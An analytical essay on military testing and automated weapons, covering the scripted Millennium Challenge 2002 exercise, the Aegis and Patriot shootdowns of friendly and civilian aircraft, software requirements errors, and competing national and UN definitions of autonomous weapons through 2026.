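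After Blue issued an ultimatum, Van Riper decided to attack first. He knew that Blue could intercept electronic messages, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and airfield towers signaled to pilots with lights. His forces launched missiles from land, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. By Zenko's account, they sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes. The controllers then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship. Van Riper reported that they based the number on how many ships Blue needed to continue.

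General William Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, defended the restart at a press briefing (U.S. Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). Thousands of real troops were waiting to practice a landing, and the command had their transport planes for only 36 hours. According to the blog post *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked why a commander who dies on the first day should sit idle for the next 13 days.

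Kernan also gave reasons to doubt that the original defeat was realistic. Training rules had kept the real ships in lanes near the shore, and the simulation moved the virtual fleet to match, although the Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. When the staff turned on the software for the ships' defenses, it fired at civilian traffic, so they turned it off. The sinking therefore shows that Red's tactics could surprise Blue, but it is weak evidence of how many ships a real fleet would have lost.

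Restarts are an ordinary part of war games, and they do little harm if the organizers take the first result seriously. The usual warning example is a Japanese game held before the Battle of Midway in 1942, which the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) cites as a precedent. Umpires ruled that Japanese carriers had been sunk, but a senior officer reduced the losses and later returned one of the ships to play. About a month later, American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers in the battle itself.

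The controls imposed after the restart are harder to defend. From July 29, the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Other interventions went further:

- Controllers had Red switch on the radars of its air defense missiles so that Blue could find and destroy them.
- They forbade Red to shoot at Blue's transport aircraft during the landing.
- When Blue could not gather enough troops to take four islands, they scripted a surrender on two.
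- Blue could not find Red's commander, so they scripted his location every day until his planned death on August 9.

The shortage of time explains why the real troops had to land, but not why the simulation had to record a success. The controllers could have let the paratroopers jump for practice while Red shot down their simulated aircraft, and then reported both results.

Kernan insisted that the command had not decided the outcome in advance, but according to its own final report, as quoted by Zenko, "This scripting ensured a blue team operational victory". Van Riper distrusted the concepts and wanted to defeat them, but his report matches the command's on this central point, and he rated several other flaws, such as the pro-Blue news coverage, as minor.

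Some of the exercise's findings can hold even though it was scripted, but a scripted victory cannot support a claim that Blue would win quickly. Kernan reported that the commander had kept in touch with more than 400 planners and subordinates from an aircraft, losing contact for only about 15 minutes. That result does not depend on who won the battle. He recommended two of the four main concepts, which mostly concerned how headquarters and agencies work together, and said the more ambitious ones needed more work. Other officials were less careful. According to Zenko, they stressed that the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts.

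### How can an outsider tell a demonstration from a test?

The most useful sign that an exercise tests an idea is that its organizers wrote down beforehand a result that would count against it. Joint Forces Command's analysis plan, which Van Riper quotes, defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, and did not include rejection. The criterion for the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun was flawed, but it was possible for a gun to fail it.

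An exercise is also easier to judge when readers know who could change the conditions or the score, and whether anyone did so after seeing the results. A restart is easier to trust when the organizers publish both the first and second outcomes. The Pentagon released Van Riper's report, with parts blacked out, only after a request that took eleven years, according to the National Security Archive (2024). An independent evaluator with the same data adds a safeguard, although the evaluator's scenario can also be wrong. As MacKenzie argued about missile tests, someone always has to judge whether a test resembles wartime use.

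A test report can omit how far a trial fell short of its plan. In one trial of the Sergeant York, the Army planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles (6,400 km). It fired about 3,600 rounds, and the gun broke down so often that it traveled less than 300 miles. The data sheet sent to Congress noted only that the Army had done less than planned, according to Connor. An outsider can sometimes find such gaps without secret data by comparing the original plan with the final report.

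Finally, an outsider can ask what would happen if the system failed. The Army's options to buy the Sergeant York at a fixed price depended on calendar dates instead of test results, so waiting for better evidence could mean losing that price. The Army had ordered 146 guns before the first realistic operational test. A 1983 law requires a report from the independent test office before full production, but GAO pointed out that a program could still begin low-rate production without one.

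## What happens when an automated weapon meets conditions its requirements left out?

The Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York before it went to war, but two other automated air defenses entered American service and shot down aircraft that threatened nobody. In 1988 the Navy cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis combat system, destroyed an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. In 2003 Army crews with Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Engineers had automated both weapons to cope with heavy attacks, in which much of what a crew sees is hostile, but the crews used them where almost every aircraft was civilian or friendly.

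### What Aegis was supposed to do

Aegis links a powerful radar, computers and missiles to protect a fleet. During the Cold War, the Navy expected Soviet forces to launch many missiles at its carriers at once, faster than a crew could track them by hand. RCA, an electronics company, won the main contract in 1969 and built a system that could follow many targets and automate most of the steps up to firing.

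In 1988, Iran and Iraq were attacking each other's shipping in the Persian Gulf, yet 18 commercial air routes crossed the area and covered at least half of its waters, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). More than 1,000 airliners flew through each week. The Navy had good reason to send an Aegis ship, its best defense against Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles, but the ship's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones were meant "primarily for the open ocean environment".

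The ship's displays were also poorly suited to the job. The captain sat in front of large screens, each about a meter square, that showed every aircraft as a symbol with its course and speed but could not show live altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, someone had to read its altitude on a smaller screen at a console, remember it, and compare it with a later reading.

Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with similar equipment during the Vietnam War, saw this problem in the 1970s. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that he wanted the display to include the rate of climb or descent, but lost the argument with his boss. Jaffe also recalled that the Navy discussed the software requirements with the company in a single meeting of a few hours.

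GAO criticized the Aegis tests in an audit released three weeks after the shootdown but based on interviews conducted before it. Testers had used a land site in New Jersey that could not fire missiles. In the trials at sea, the targets always came from a predictable area, and crews could guess that an attack was coming when other aircraft left. Such trials measure how well a crew shoots at an attacker but provide little evidence of whether the crew would hold fire on an airliner.

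### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

On the morning of July 3, 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats after one group had fired at its helicopter. Iran Air Flight 655 then took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Military aircraft also used the airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The Navy had warned the ship about the fighters. The airliner's normal route led almost straight toward the *Vincennes*.

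| Iranian time | Distance from ship (km) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Events on the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 87 | Taking off | Radar detects the plane; an operator labels it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 81 | 2,500 | A sailor looks for the flight in the airline timetable |
| 10:20 | 63 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military code, and others hear "F-14" |
| 10:21 | 54 | 7,000 | An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft; the captain raises a hand in reply |
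| 10:22 | 37 | 10,000 | The captain had planned to fire at this distance but waits |
| 10:23 | 30 | 11,230 | Reports that the plane is descending begin soon afterward |
| 10:24 | 19 | 12,950 | The ship launches two missiles |
| 10:24 | 15 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

The report of an F-14 probably came from a quirk of the equipment. Military and civilian aircraft carry radios that answer an electronic challenge with a code. An operator selected the airliner on his console, but the equipment kept listening for replies from where the airliner had been when he selected it. For almost 90 seconds, as the airliner flew toward the ship, he kept challenging aircraft near Bandar Abbas. The military code he saw could have come from a plane on the ground there, because the weather that day carried signals unusually far. The ship's main computer recorded only the airliner's own code, a type that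 civilian aircraft use.

The ship broadcast warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies. It gave a course and speed but not the four-digit code that the airliner was transmitting, so a pilot could not easily know which aircraft the ship meant. The airliner's pilot was probably also too busy talking to air traffic controllers to listen to the distress channel.

The plane climbed the whole way, gaining about 1,700 feet in the last minute before the missile launch, while a sailor told the captain's staff that it was losing 1,000 feet per mile. The investigators thought he might have reported the plane's decreasing distance as its altitude. Navy doctors suggested that under stress he had unconsciously fitted the evidence to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Another crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the plane passed through 33 seconds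 after the missile hit it.

Ding describes another possible cause of the reports that the airliner was descending. Two ships had given the airliner different track numbers, and Aegis kept one and reused the other for a Navy plane landing on a distant carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received information about the Navy plane. The official inquiry denied that two aircraft had shared a number, but its timeline records an operator selecting the old number and getting a plane about 200 km away. The mix-up is therefore plausible, though nobody has shown that it caused the reports.

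### Did the crew or the design cause the shootdown?

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that nobody had been negligent. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* used leaks to report that the operators had been blamed. Fogarty did find that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

A good deal of evidence counts against the crew. The officer who advised the captain on air defense could have checked the altitude on his console, but he repeated what others were shouting. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, judged that the plane was no threat, though it was not flying toward his ship. Earlier command decisions also mattered. The Navy had sent the *Vincennes* to the Gulf at five days' notice, so it missed two exercises designed for the region. Its captain had moved his most experienced air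 defense officer to the seat beside him, leaving a less experienced one to coordinate the air picture.

But even the officials who defended the captain wanted changes to the weapon system. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended more work on the displays and a way to indicate "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. The Pentagon promised to modify the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

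Nobody knows whether Jaffe's indicator would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", which would mean the most important omission was in the display. Crowe thought the report probably made no difference, because the plane was still approaching from a military airfield during a battle and had ignored every warning. If he was right, the captain needed a way to recognize an airliner within a few minutes. Aegis did not offer one, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. Either way, the design made the mistake easier to commit, though a better crew might have avoided it.

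### How Patriot inherited a plan for nuclear war

Patriot is a mobile Army missile system with two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier defense against nuclear missiles. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, learned from one of the contractor's engineers that they had adapted Safeguard's logic. Safeguard was meant to operate at the edge of space in the first minutes of a nuclear war, when accepting a high risk of error made sense. Patriot operates much lower, among friendly aircraft. Hawley's early work suggested that its rules were too "brittle" for ambiguous cases. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

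That changed with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to control every step, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was pleased with the results, although outside scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the risks of relying on automation, but the Army then reduced its crews' experience and training time. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army investigator told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

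Hawley also criticized the content of the training. Crews practiced fixed drills until they could perform them correctly, and the Army took that as proof they were ready. The crews learned to trust the system's classifications but got little practice in judging when to doubt them.

Some of the technical faults were also known beforehand. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Army neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it, according to the analyst Paul Scharre, whom Ding quotes. The electronic system for recognizing friendly aircraft had also performed badly in many exercises. The Defense Science Board (2005) wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix the system.

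### The Tornado and the F/A-18

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile and destroyed it, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They thought a missile was coming toward their radar, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defense.

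The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from all over the world. The Tornado met these criteria while descending to land. The inquiry thought they should have been tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. This is unusually direct evidence linking an imagined threat to a death, since the aircraft met criteria written for enemies that were not in this war.

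The definition was one of several causes. Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and that the Tornado's own identification equipment had failed. The Aviation Safety Network also lists crew training, the rules of engagement, the routes assigned to aircraft, and the battery's isolation from other units among the factors.

Two days later, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked onto his plane. No one was hurt. By then, commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot fired, so they ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode.

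In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted them to prepare, but the computers were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once. When the interceptor neared the false target, it switched on its seeker, found a Navy F/A-18, and killed the pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley doubts that the crew knew for certain what they had hit.

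An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he did not stop the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, since the crew had done what the Army had trained them to do. The precaution commanders had improvised during the war was also dangerous, because an order that sounded like preparation now had the effect of an order to fire.

### Why the same error rate was more dangerous in 2003

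Patriot succeeded at its main task. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each missile. The Defense Science Board concluded that the automatic procedures, which a heavy missile attack would require, were poorly suited to these conditions.

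Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile and never misses a real one.

| Situation | Real missiles | Friendly flights | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy raid (invented) | 900 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 9 | 41,000 | 4.1 | 31% |

An operator in the heavy raid would be right to trust nearly every alarm. The same trust would be deadly in Iraq, even with the same software, because the numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft were different.

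This also explains why testing might not have revealed the danger. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate was lower, testers would have needed about 61,000 friendly flights without a shootdown, about 50% more than in the whole campaign.

The board wanted to give operators more control. Hawley agreed they needed it but doubted they could use it well without much better training. An Army general had asked him how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and Hawley argued that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. More human control also carries a risk, because in a large raid a crew that checks every target may let missiles through.

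The case for blaming design is stronger for Patriot than for Aegis, because Patriot's software gave its crews the wrong answer and little time to question it, while the *Vincennes* crew misread correct data. But several of Patriot's faults had already appeared in tests and exercises. With those faults, the Army failed more by not acting on what its testers had found than by not imagining what could go wrong.

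Ding goes further and argues that the usual way of developing military software makes accidents more likely, because operators can comment only when it is too late to change the design. The Aegis and Patriot records are consistent with this. However, all three of his accident cases come from programs that worked this way, and he does not compare them with the many similar programs that had no serious accident. The cases can show how late feedback contributed to these accidents, but not how much it raises the risk in general.

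### Why dangerous software errors often begin in requirements

An earlier Patriot failure shows how a small software error can become deadly when people use a system in an unexpected way. In February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, a fraction it could not store exactly, so it lost about 0.000000095 seconds with each count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, its clock was off by

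3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometer in that time, so the radar searched the wrong place. The error hardly mattered if a crew restarted the computer every few hours. Specialists knew about it and had written a correction, but they did not expect anyone to leave the system running that long.

*Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Lutz, 1993) traces the origins of errors that engineers found while testing the assembled systems of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Robyn Lutz, a software engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, classified 87 of Voyager's errors and 122 of Galileo's as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. These errors came most often from differences between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, or from misunderstandings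 about how the software would interact with the rest of the craft.

Her sample probably overstates the share of requirements errors, since programmers had removed many simple coding mistakes before engineers tested the assembled systems. But requirements errors matter most in a finished weapon, because they can survive ordinary checks of the code.

Requirements can also be incomplete without being wrong. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski studied changes to the software of seven spacecraft after launch. When a dangerous problem led engineers to change the requirements, they usually added a new one to deal with a rare event or failing hardware, and rarely had to correct an old one. In a later article, *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004), Lutz and Mikulski argued that engineers continue to discover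 requirements after a system enters use. A space probe's controllers often have time to send new software, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, blames unsafe requirements for nearly all software accidents. She distinguishes safety from reliability because software can reliably follow an unsafe specification. Her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World* treats safety as a problem of controlling the whole system, including its operators and managers, instead of preventing each part from failing.

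Jaffe, the engineer who had argued over the Aegis display, later worked with Leveson on ways to find gaps in requirements before anyone writes the code. One of their rules is that a specification must say what the software should do when expected information does not arrive. For Patriot, that would mean deciding in advance how to treat a friendly aircraft whose identification equipment has failed. Another rule limits how old information may be before the software stops using it.

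A weakness of Leveson's claim about requirements is that, after an accident, anyone can describe its cause as a missing requirement. "Do not shoot down airliners" would have covered Flight 655, but the engineers would not have known from it what to build. The claim is more convincing when somebody identified the specific omission beforehand. Jaffe says he did so for the altitude display, although this depends on his recollection decades later. Patriot's testers did so for aircraft that resembled anti-radiation missiles. The false track that led to the F/A-18 pilot's death is a weaker example, because it came from an interaction between radars that would have been hard to predict.

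### Training data as an unwritten requirement

Aegis, the Patriot of 2003 and Lutz's spacecraft all followed rules that people had written. With a system that learns from data, developers may still write "recognize hostile aircraft" in the requirement, but the examples they collect largely determine what the software treats as hostile. The training set therefore serves partly as a requirement, though often no one has approved it as one.

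Records from the Gulf in 1988 show how such a training set could go wrong. In the month before the shootdown, American ships radioed 150 challenges to approaching aircraft. Of these, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A classifier trained on those records would have had just two examples of airliners, the most common kind of aircraft in the region. Airliners would have been scarce in the data because crews mostly challenged aircraft that worried them, not because anyone had decided to leave airliners out.

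The proportions in a training set matter even when it includes every type of object. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft, and it reports a 99% chance that a new object is a missile. In odds, that is 99 to 1. If the two groups look the same in use but appear in the proportions of 2003, the correct odds are

99 × (9 / 41,000) ≈ 0.022

which is a probability of about 2%. An engineer can correct for this easily if the proportions are known in advance, but they depend on the war.

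Aegis and Patriot show that a system can meet its specification and still be dangerous where its designers' assumptions are false, and this lesson applies to learned classifiers too. Lutz's counts do not carry over, because she traced errors to particular statements in documents, and a learned classifier may have no such statements. An omission is also harder to find in a million images than in a list of rules, so validation has to include checking what the data contain.

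Learned systems also have some advantages. A classifier may recognize an airliner of a type it has never seen, while a program with a fixed list would fail. Developers can also add examples of a newly discovered problem without writing a new rule, though retraining can change how the system handles other cases, so they have to retest those. Leveson's emphasis on the whole system still applies, since an army can require a second source of identification near an air route however the software works. This emphasis is relevant to the AI tools that help people choose targets in 2026, because the person who approves a target may know little about the data behind the suggestion.

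After the shootdown of Flight 655, Fogarty recommended that the Navy's live missile exercises include drones flying like airliners and transmitting civilian codes near simulated attackers. Developers could put similar cases in a training set, and testers could count them before the system goes to sea.

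## Do definitions built on imagined machines weaken safety rules?

Governments try to prevent accidents like those with Aegis and Patriot partly by making rules for autonomous weapons as a class, which requires defining which weapons belong to it. If officials define an autonomous weapon by abilities that no machine has yet shown, the rules may cover no weapon that anyone can buy and exclude existing weapons that choose their own targets.

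A loitering munition shows the problem. It is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area and then dives into a target. Suppose a crew loads one with the signal patterns of five types of enemy radar and sends it over a valley for two hours, with no way to call it back after launch. The munition picks a radar that matches one of the patterns and destroys it.

This is old technology. Since the 1990s, Israel has sold a munition called Harpy that works broadly this way. In the 1991 Gulf War, British aircraft fired ALARM, a missile that could hang from a parachute until a silent radar transmitted again. The weapon in the example cannot detect who is near the radar, and an enemy could put a transmitter on the roof of a hospital.

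### Britain's definition of 2011

In a doctrine note of March 2011, the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Such a machine would examine its surroundings and choose how to achieve what its commander wanted. The ministry classed a machine that only followed rules, however complex, as "automated".

The ministry kept this definition when it revised its doctrine in 2017. It acknowledged that weapons of this kind did not exist and were unlikely to appear soon, and said that Britain had no intention of developing them. This statement ruled out no weapon that existed at the time, although it sounded like a limit on British weapons. The ministry could have bought thousands of the radar-hunting munitions without contradicting it, because they cannot understand a commander's intent.

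In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. It thought the difference would make international agreement harder, and asked the government to adopt a definition closer to other countries' within eight months. The government replied that it had no plans to do so.

By 2023 the ministry had no official definition of an autonomous weapon. Another Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, was surprised by this and proposed defining one as a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further interaction with an operator. The government, which had argued that a narrow definition could soon be out of date and hinder international talks, declined in early 2024. That is a reasonable criticism of the 2011 wording, but much less so of the committee's, which depends on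 what the weapon does rather than how clever it is.

The government relies instead on a 2022 policy that requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that use AI. The policy has the advantage of covering both simple and advanced systems, but outsiders cannot easily check how much involvement is enough.

The munition was still subject to other rules under the old definition. Britain belongs to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that requires it to review the legality of every new weapon, whatever the weapon is called. The definition did weaken the government's specific promise about autonomy.

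### China's five features

China submitted a working paper to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in April 2018. It listed five features of the weapons it wanted the talks to address:

- the weapon is lethal
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in its task
- nobody can terminate it once it has started
- it kills and maims regardless of the conditions or the target
- it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expect

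That month China also said it would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development.

A ban that applies only to weapons with every feature on a list is much weaker than one that applies to weapons with any of them. Leave out lethality, which most weapons share, and suppose that each of the other four features appears independently in one design out of five. The share of designs with all four is

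0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

or 1 in 625. The share with at least one is

1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.59

The numbers are invented, but real designs probably have all four features even less often, because few commanders would want a weapon that attacks regardless of the target. The munition in the example has at most two. Nobody can stop it after launch, and arguably nobody controls it in flight. But it attacks only certain radars and learns nothing, so the ban would not apply to it.

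In 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which have the five features, and "acceptable" ones, which people can suspend at any time and use in accordance with the laws of war. This is an improvement because it describes what a safe weapon should be like. But the munition seems to fit neither group, because it discriminates too well to be unacceptable and nobody can suspend it.

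### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012, partly to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition does not depend on how intelligent the weapon is or how autonomous the machine is as a whole.

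The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on January 25, 2023, is the current text that officials have published in full. It requires verification, validation, and realistic developmental and operational tests. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must also complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for instructions. If the software changes, including through machine learning, the weapon needs further testing.

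Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve development. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent.

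The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous, and so exempt from the senior reviews, if its designers intend it to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The radar-hunting munition is semi-autonomous if the crew assigns it one particular radar, but autonomous if it may choose any matching radar in the valley. The aircraft and software may be identical in both cases, so the concept of operations determines whether the munition needs the senior reviews. The testing rules apply either way.

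The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. It added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to help programs through the process, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. It also dropped the word "human" before "operator" in the definition. The omission matters less because the directive defines an operator as a person, as the legal scholar Sari (2026) points out.

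Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the revision an inadequate response to the risks. One reason for such criticism is that the directive sets a procedure but bans no particular weapon, as a Pentagon official quoted in Breaking Defense (2023) confirmed. The directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", also lets officials decide what is appropriate.

On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September, and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. While the update was pending, Just Security, a law and policy website, argued that the definitions needed tightening because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Yearly reviews could help the rules keep up with AI, but would also give officials a regular chance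 to loosen them.

### The wording agreed at the United Nations

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) works by consensus, so a single country can block a text.

The group changed its description of these weapons several times. In September 2025 delegates argued over whether to add "identify" to the functions "select and engage", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Because the functions are joined by "and", each one added is another condition a weapon has to meet to fall under the definition. If a separate system identified the radar and the munition only selected and attacked it, a government could argue that the munition was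 not autonomous.

On September 4, 2026, the GGE on LAWS agreed on a description that included lethality. It covers a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by an operator, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The engagement must be of a kind that "results in loss of life". The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), left lethality out of the main description and explained in a separate clause that non-lethal uses did not exclude a weapon from it.

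A government might claim that the new phrase exempts the munition because its purpose is to destroy equipment, even though a warhead that can destroy a radar can also kill the radar's crew. The group's chair ruled out that reading shortly before the group adopted its report. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that capability is what counts, and that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function.

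The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as one particular formation, and a class of targets from which the machine chooses. Only a weapon limited to a specific group can fall outside the description. The Pentagon makes a similar distinction. The table applies each definition to the munition when it is free to choose any matching radar.

| Definition | Is it an autonomous weapon? | Deciding feature | Rules that follow |
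|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2011 | No | It does not understand intent | The promise not to build such weapons does not apply; legal review does |
| China, 2018 | No | It attacks only certain targets and does not learn | The proposed ban does not apply |
| United States, 2023 | Yes | It selects and attacks without further intervention | Testing and two senior reviews |
| United Nations experts, 2026 | Yes | It can do this and can kill | Agreed elements of a possible instrument, not yet binding |

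The December 2025 draft also shows what rules might follow from a definition that includes existing weapons. States would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They would test weapons, including with "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", and ensure that people could deactivate the weapons in time or that the weapons could disable themselves. The munition could meet the last rule with a reliable self-destruct timer. China had made the inability to stop a weapon part of the definition, but the draft addresses it with a rule for all autonomous weapons.

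### Do governments choose their definitions strategically?

Thomas Christian Bächle and Jascha Bareis analyzed public military strategies and position papers from China and the United States, including papers for the United Nations talks. They treated autonomous weapons as part of a sociotechnical imaginary and asked what each government gained by describing them as it did. They found that both countries combined sober assurances about law with displays of military strength. They argue that governments deliberately use ambiguous definitions to gain legitimacy at home and to confuse or deter rivals. In their view, this makes it harder to agree on international rules.

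They do not think definitions by function fully solve the problem either. "Selecting" a target can mean telling a soldier from a civilian or a long planning process that involves many people. They give examples of what various definitions include, from landmines to humanoid robot soldiers.

The documents support the claim that definitions suited national interests. China's 2018 wording would have let it appear to favor a ban while giving up almost nothing. China had bought Harpy munitions from Israel in the 1990s. It is harder to show that the ambiguity was deliberate. Officials who sincerely thought that "autonomous" meant "beyond human control" might have written much the same paper. Public documents cannot show which explanation is right, though internal drafts might.

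The 2026 talks also suggest that definitions were a smaller obstacle than the two researchers expected. China and Britain both welcomed the experts' report, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September meeting. They did so even though the report's description is far broader than either country's earlier one. Agreement was easier because the text was not binding. Turkey, for example, joined on the understanding that the description would not limit future interpretations.

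### Narrow bans and broad procedures

A good argument for narrow definitions is that broad ones could outlaw useful machines. The Royal Navy's Phalanx gun can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, because a crew may have only seconds to react. If Britain had applied the American definition to its promise never to build autonomous weapons, it would have had to give up Phalanx's automatic mode or break the promise.

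Governments can also successfully ban a weapon before armies use it widely. In 1995 the parties to the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. That ban was based on a physical effect that engineers could measure, but nobody has a comparable measurement for "understanding higher level intent".

The Pentagon avoids the Phalanx problem by using a broad definition and varying the procedure. It does not require senior review for certain supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against sudden attacks by missiles and other equipment. This makes sense for a gun that shoots at missiles over open water. But the exemption would probably also cover some uses of Aegis and Patriot, the kinds of weapon with the clearest record of destroying airliners and friendly aircraft. Those weapons would still need realistic tests, but the tests would be of little use unless they included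 civilian and friendly air traffic.

Broad definitions can also lead to rules about speculation. Sari, who also wrote the *EJIL: Talk!* article, gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Earlier drafts covered only technology "functionally integrated" with a weapon, which excluded the station because the battery could fire without it. The final text covers components "operating together". The chair thought the meaning was the same, but Sari doubts this in the *EJIL: Talk!* article because, in a modern network, the sensor that finds a target and the weapon that hits it can change from one attack to the next.

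A force with 20 sensors, five analysis programs and ten weapons could form 1,000 chains with one of each. Lawyers and testers would have to examine combinations that nobody may ever use if every possible chain counts as a weapon, but they may overlook the software that directed a munition to its search area if only the munition counts. CSIS favors treating the whole chain as a weapon system. A workable compromise might be to review the chains a unit plans to use and prohibit the rest until someone has tested them, though commanders in a war would be tempted to improvise.

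### Where the talks stood at the end of 2026

Austria complained in September that a few delegations had forced major changes to the experts' report at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). According to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), 163 countries voted on October 29 for a United Nations resolution on the subject.

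The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement, but under the consensus rule a majority could not overrule the objectors.

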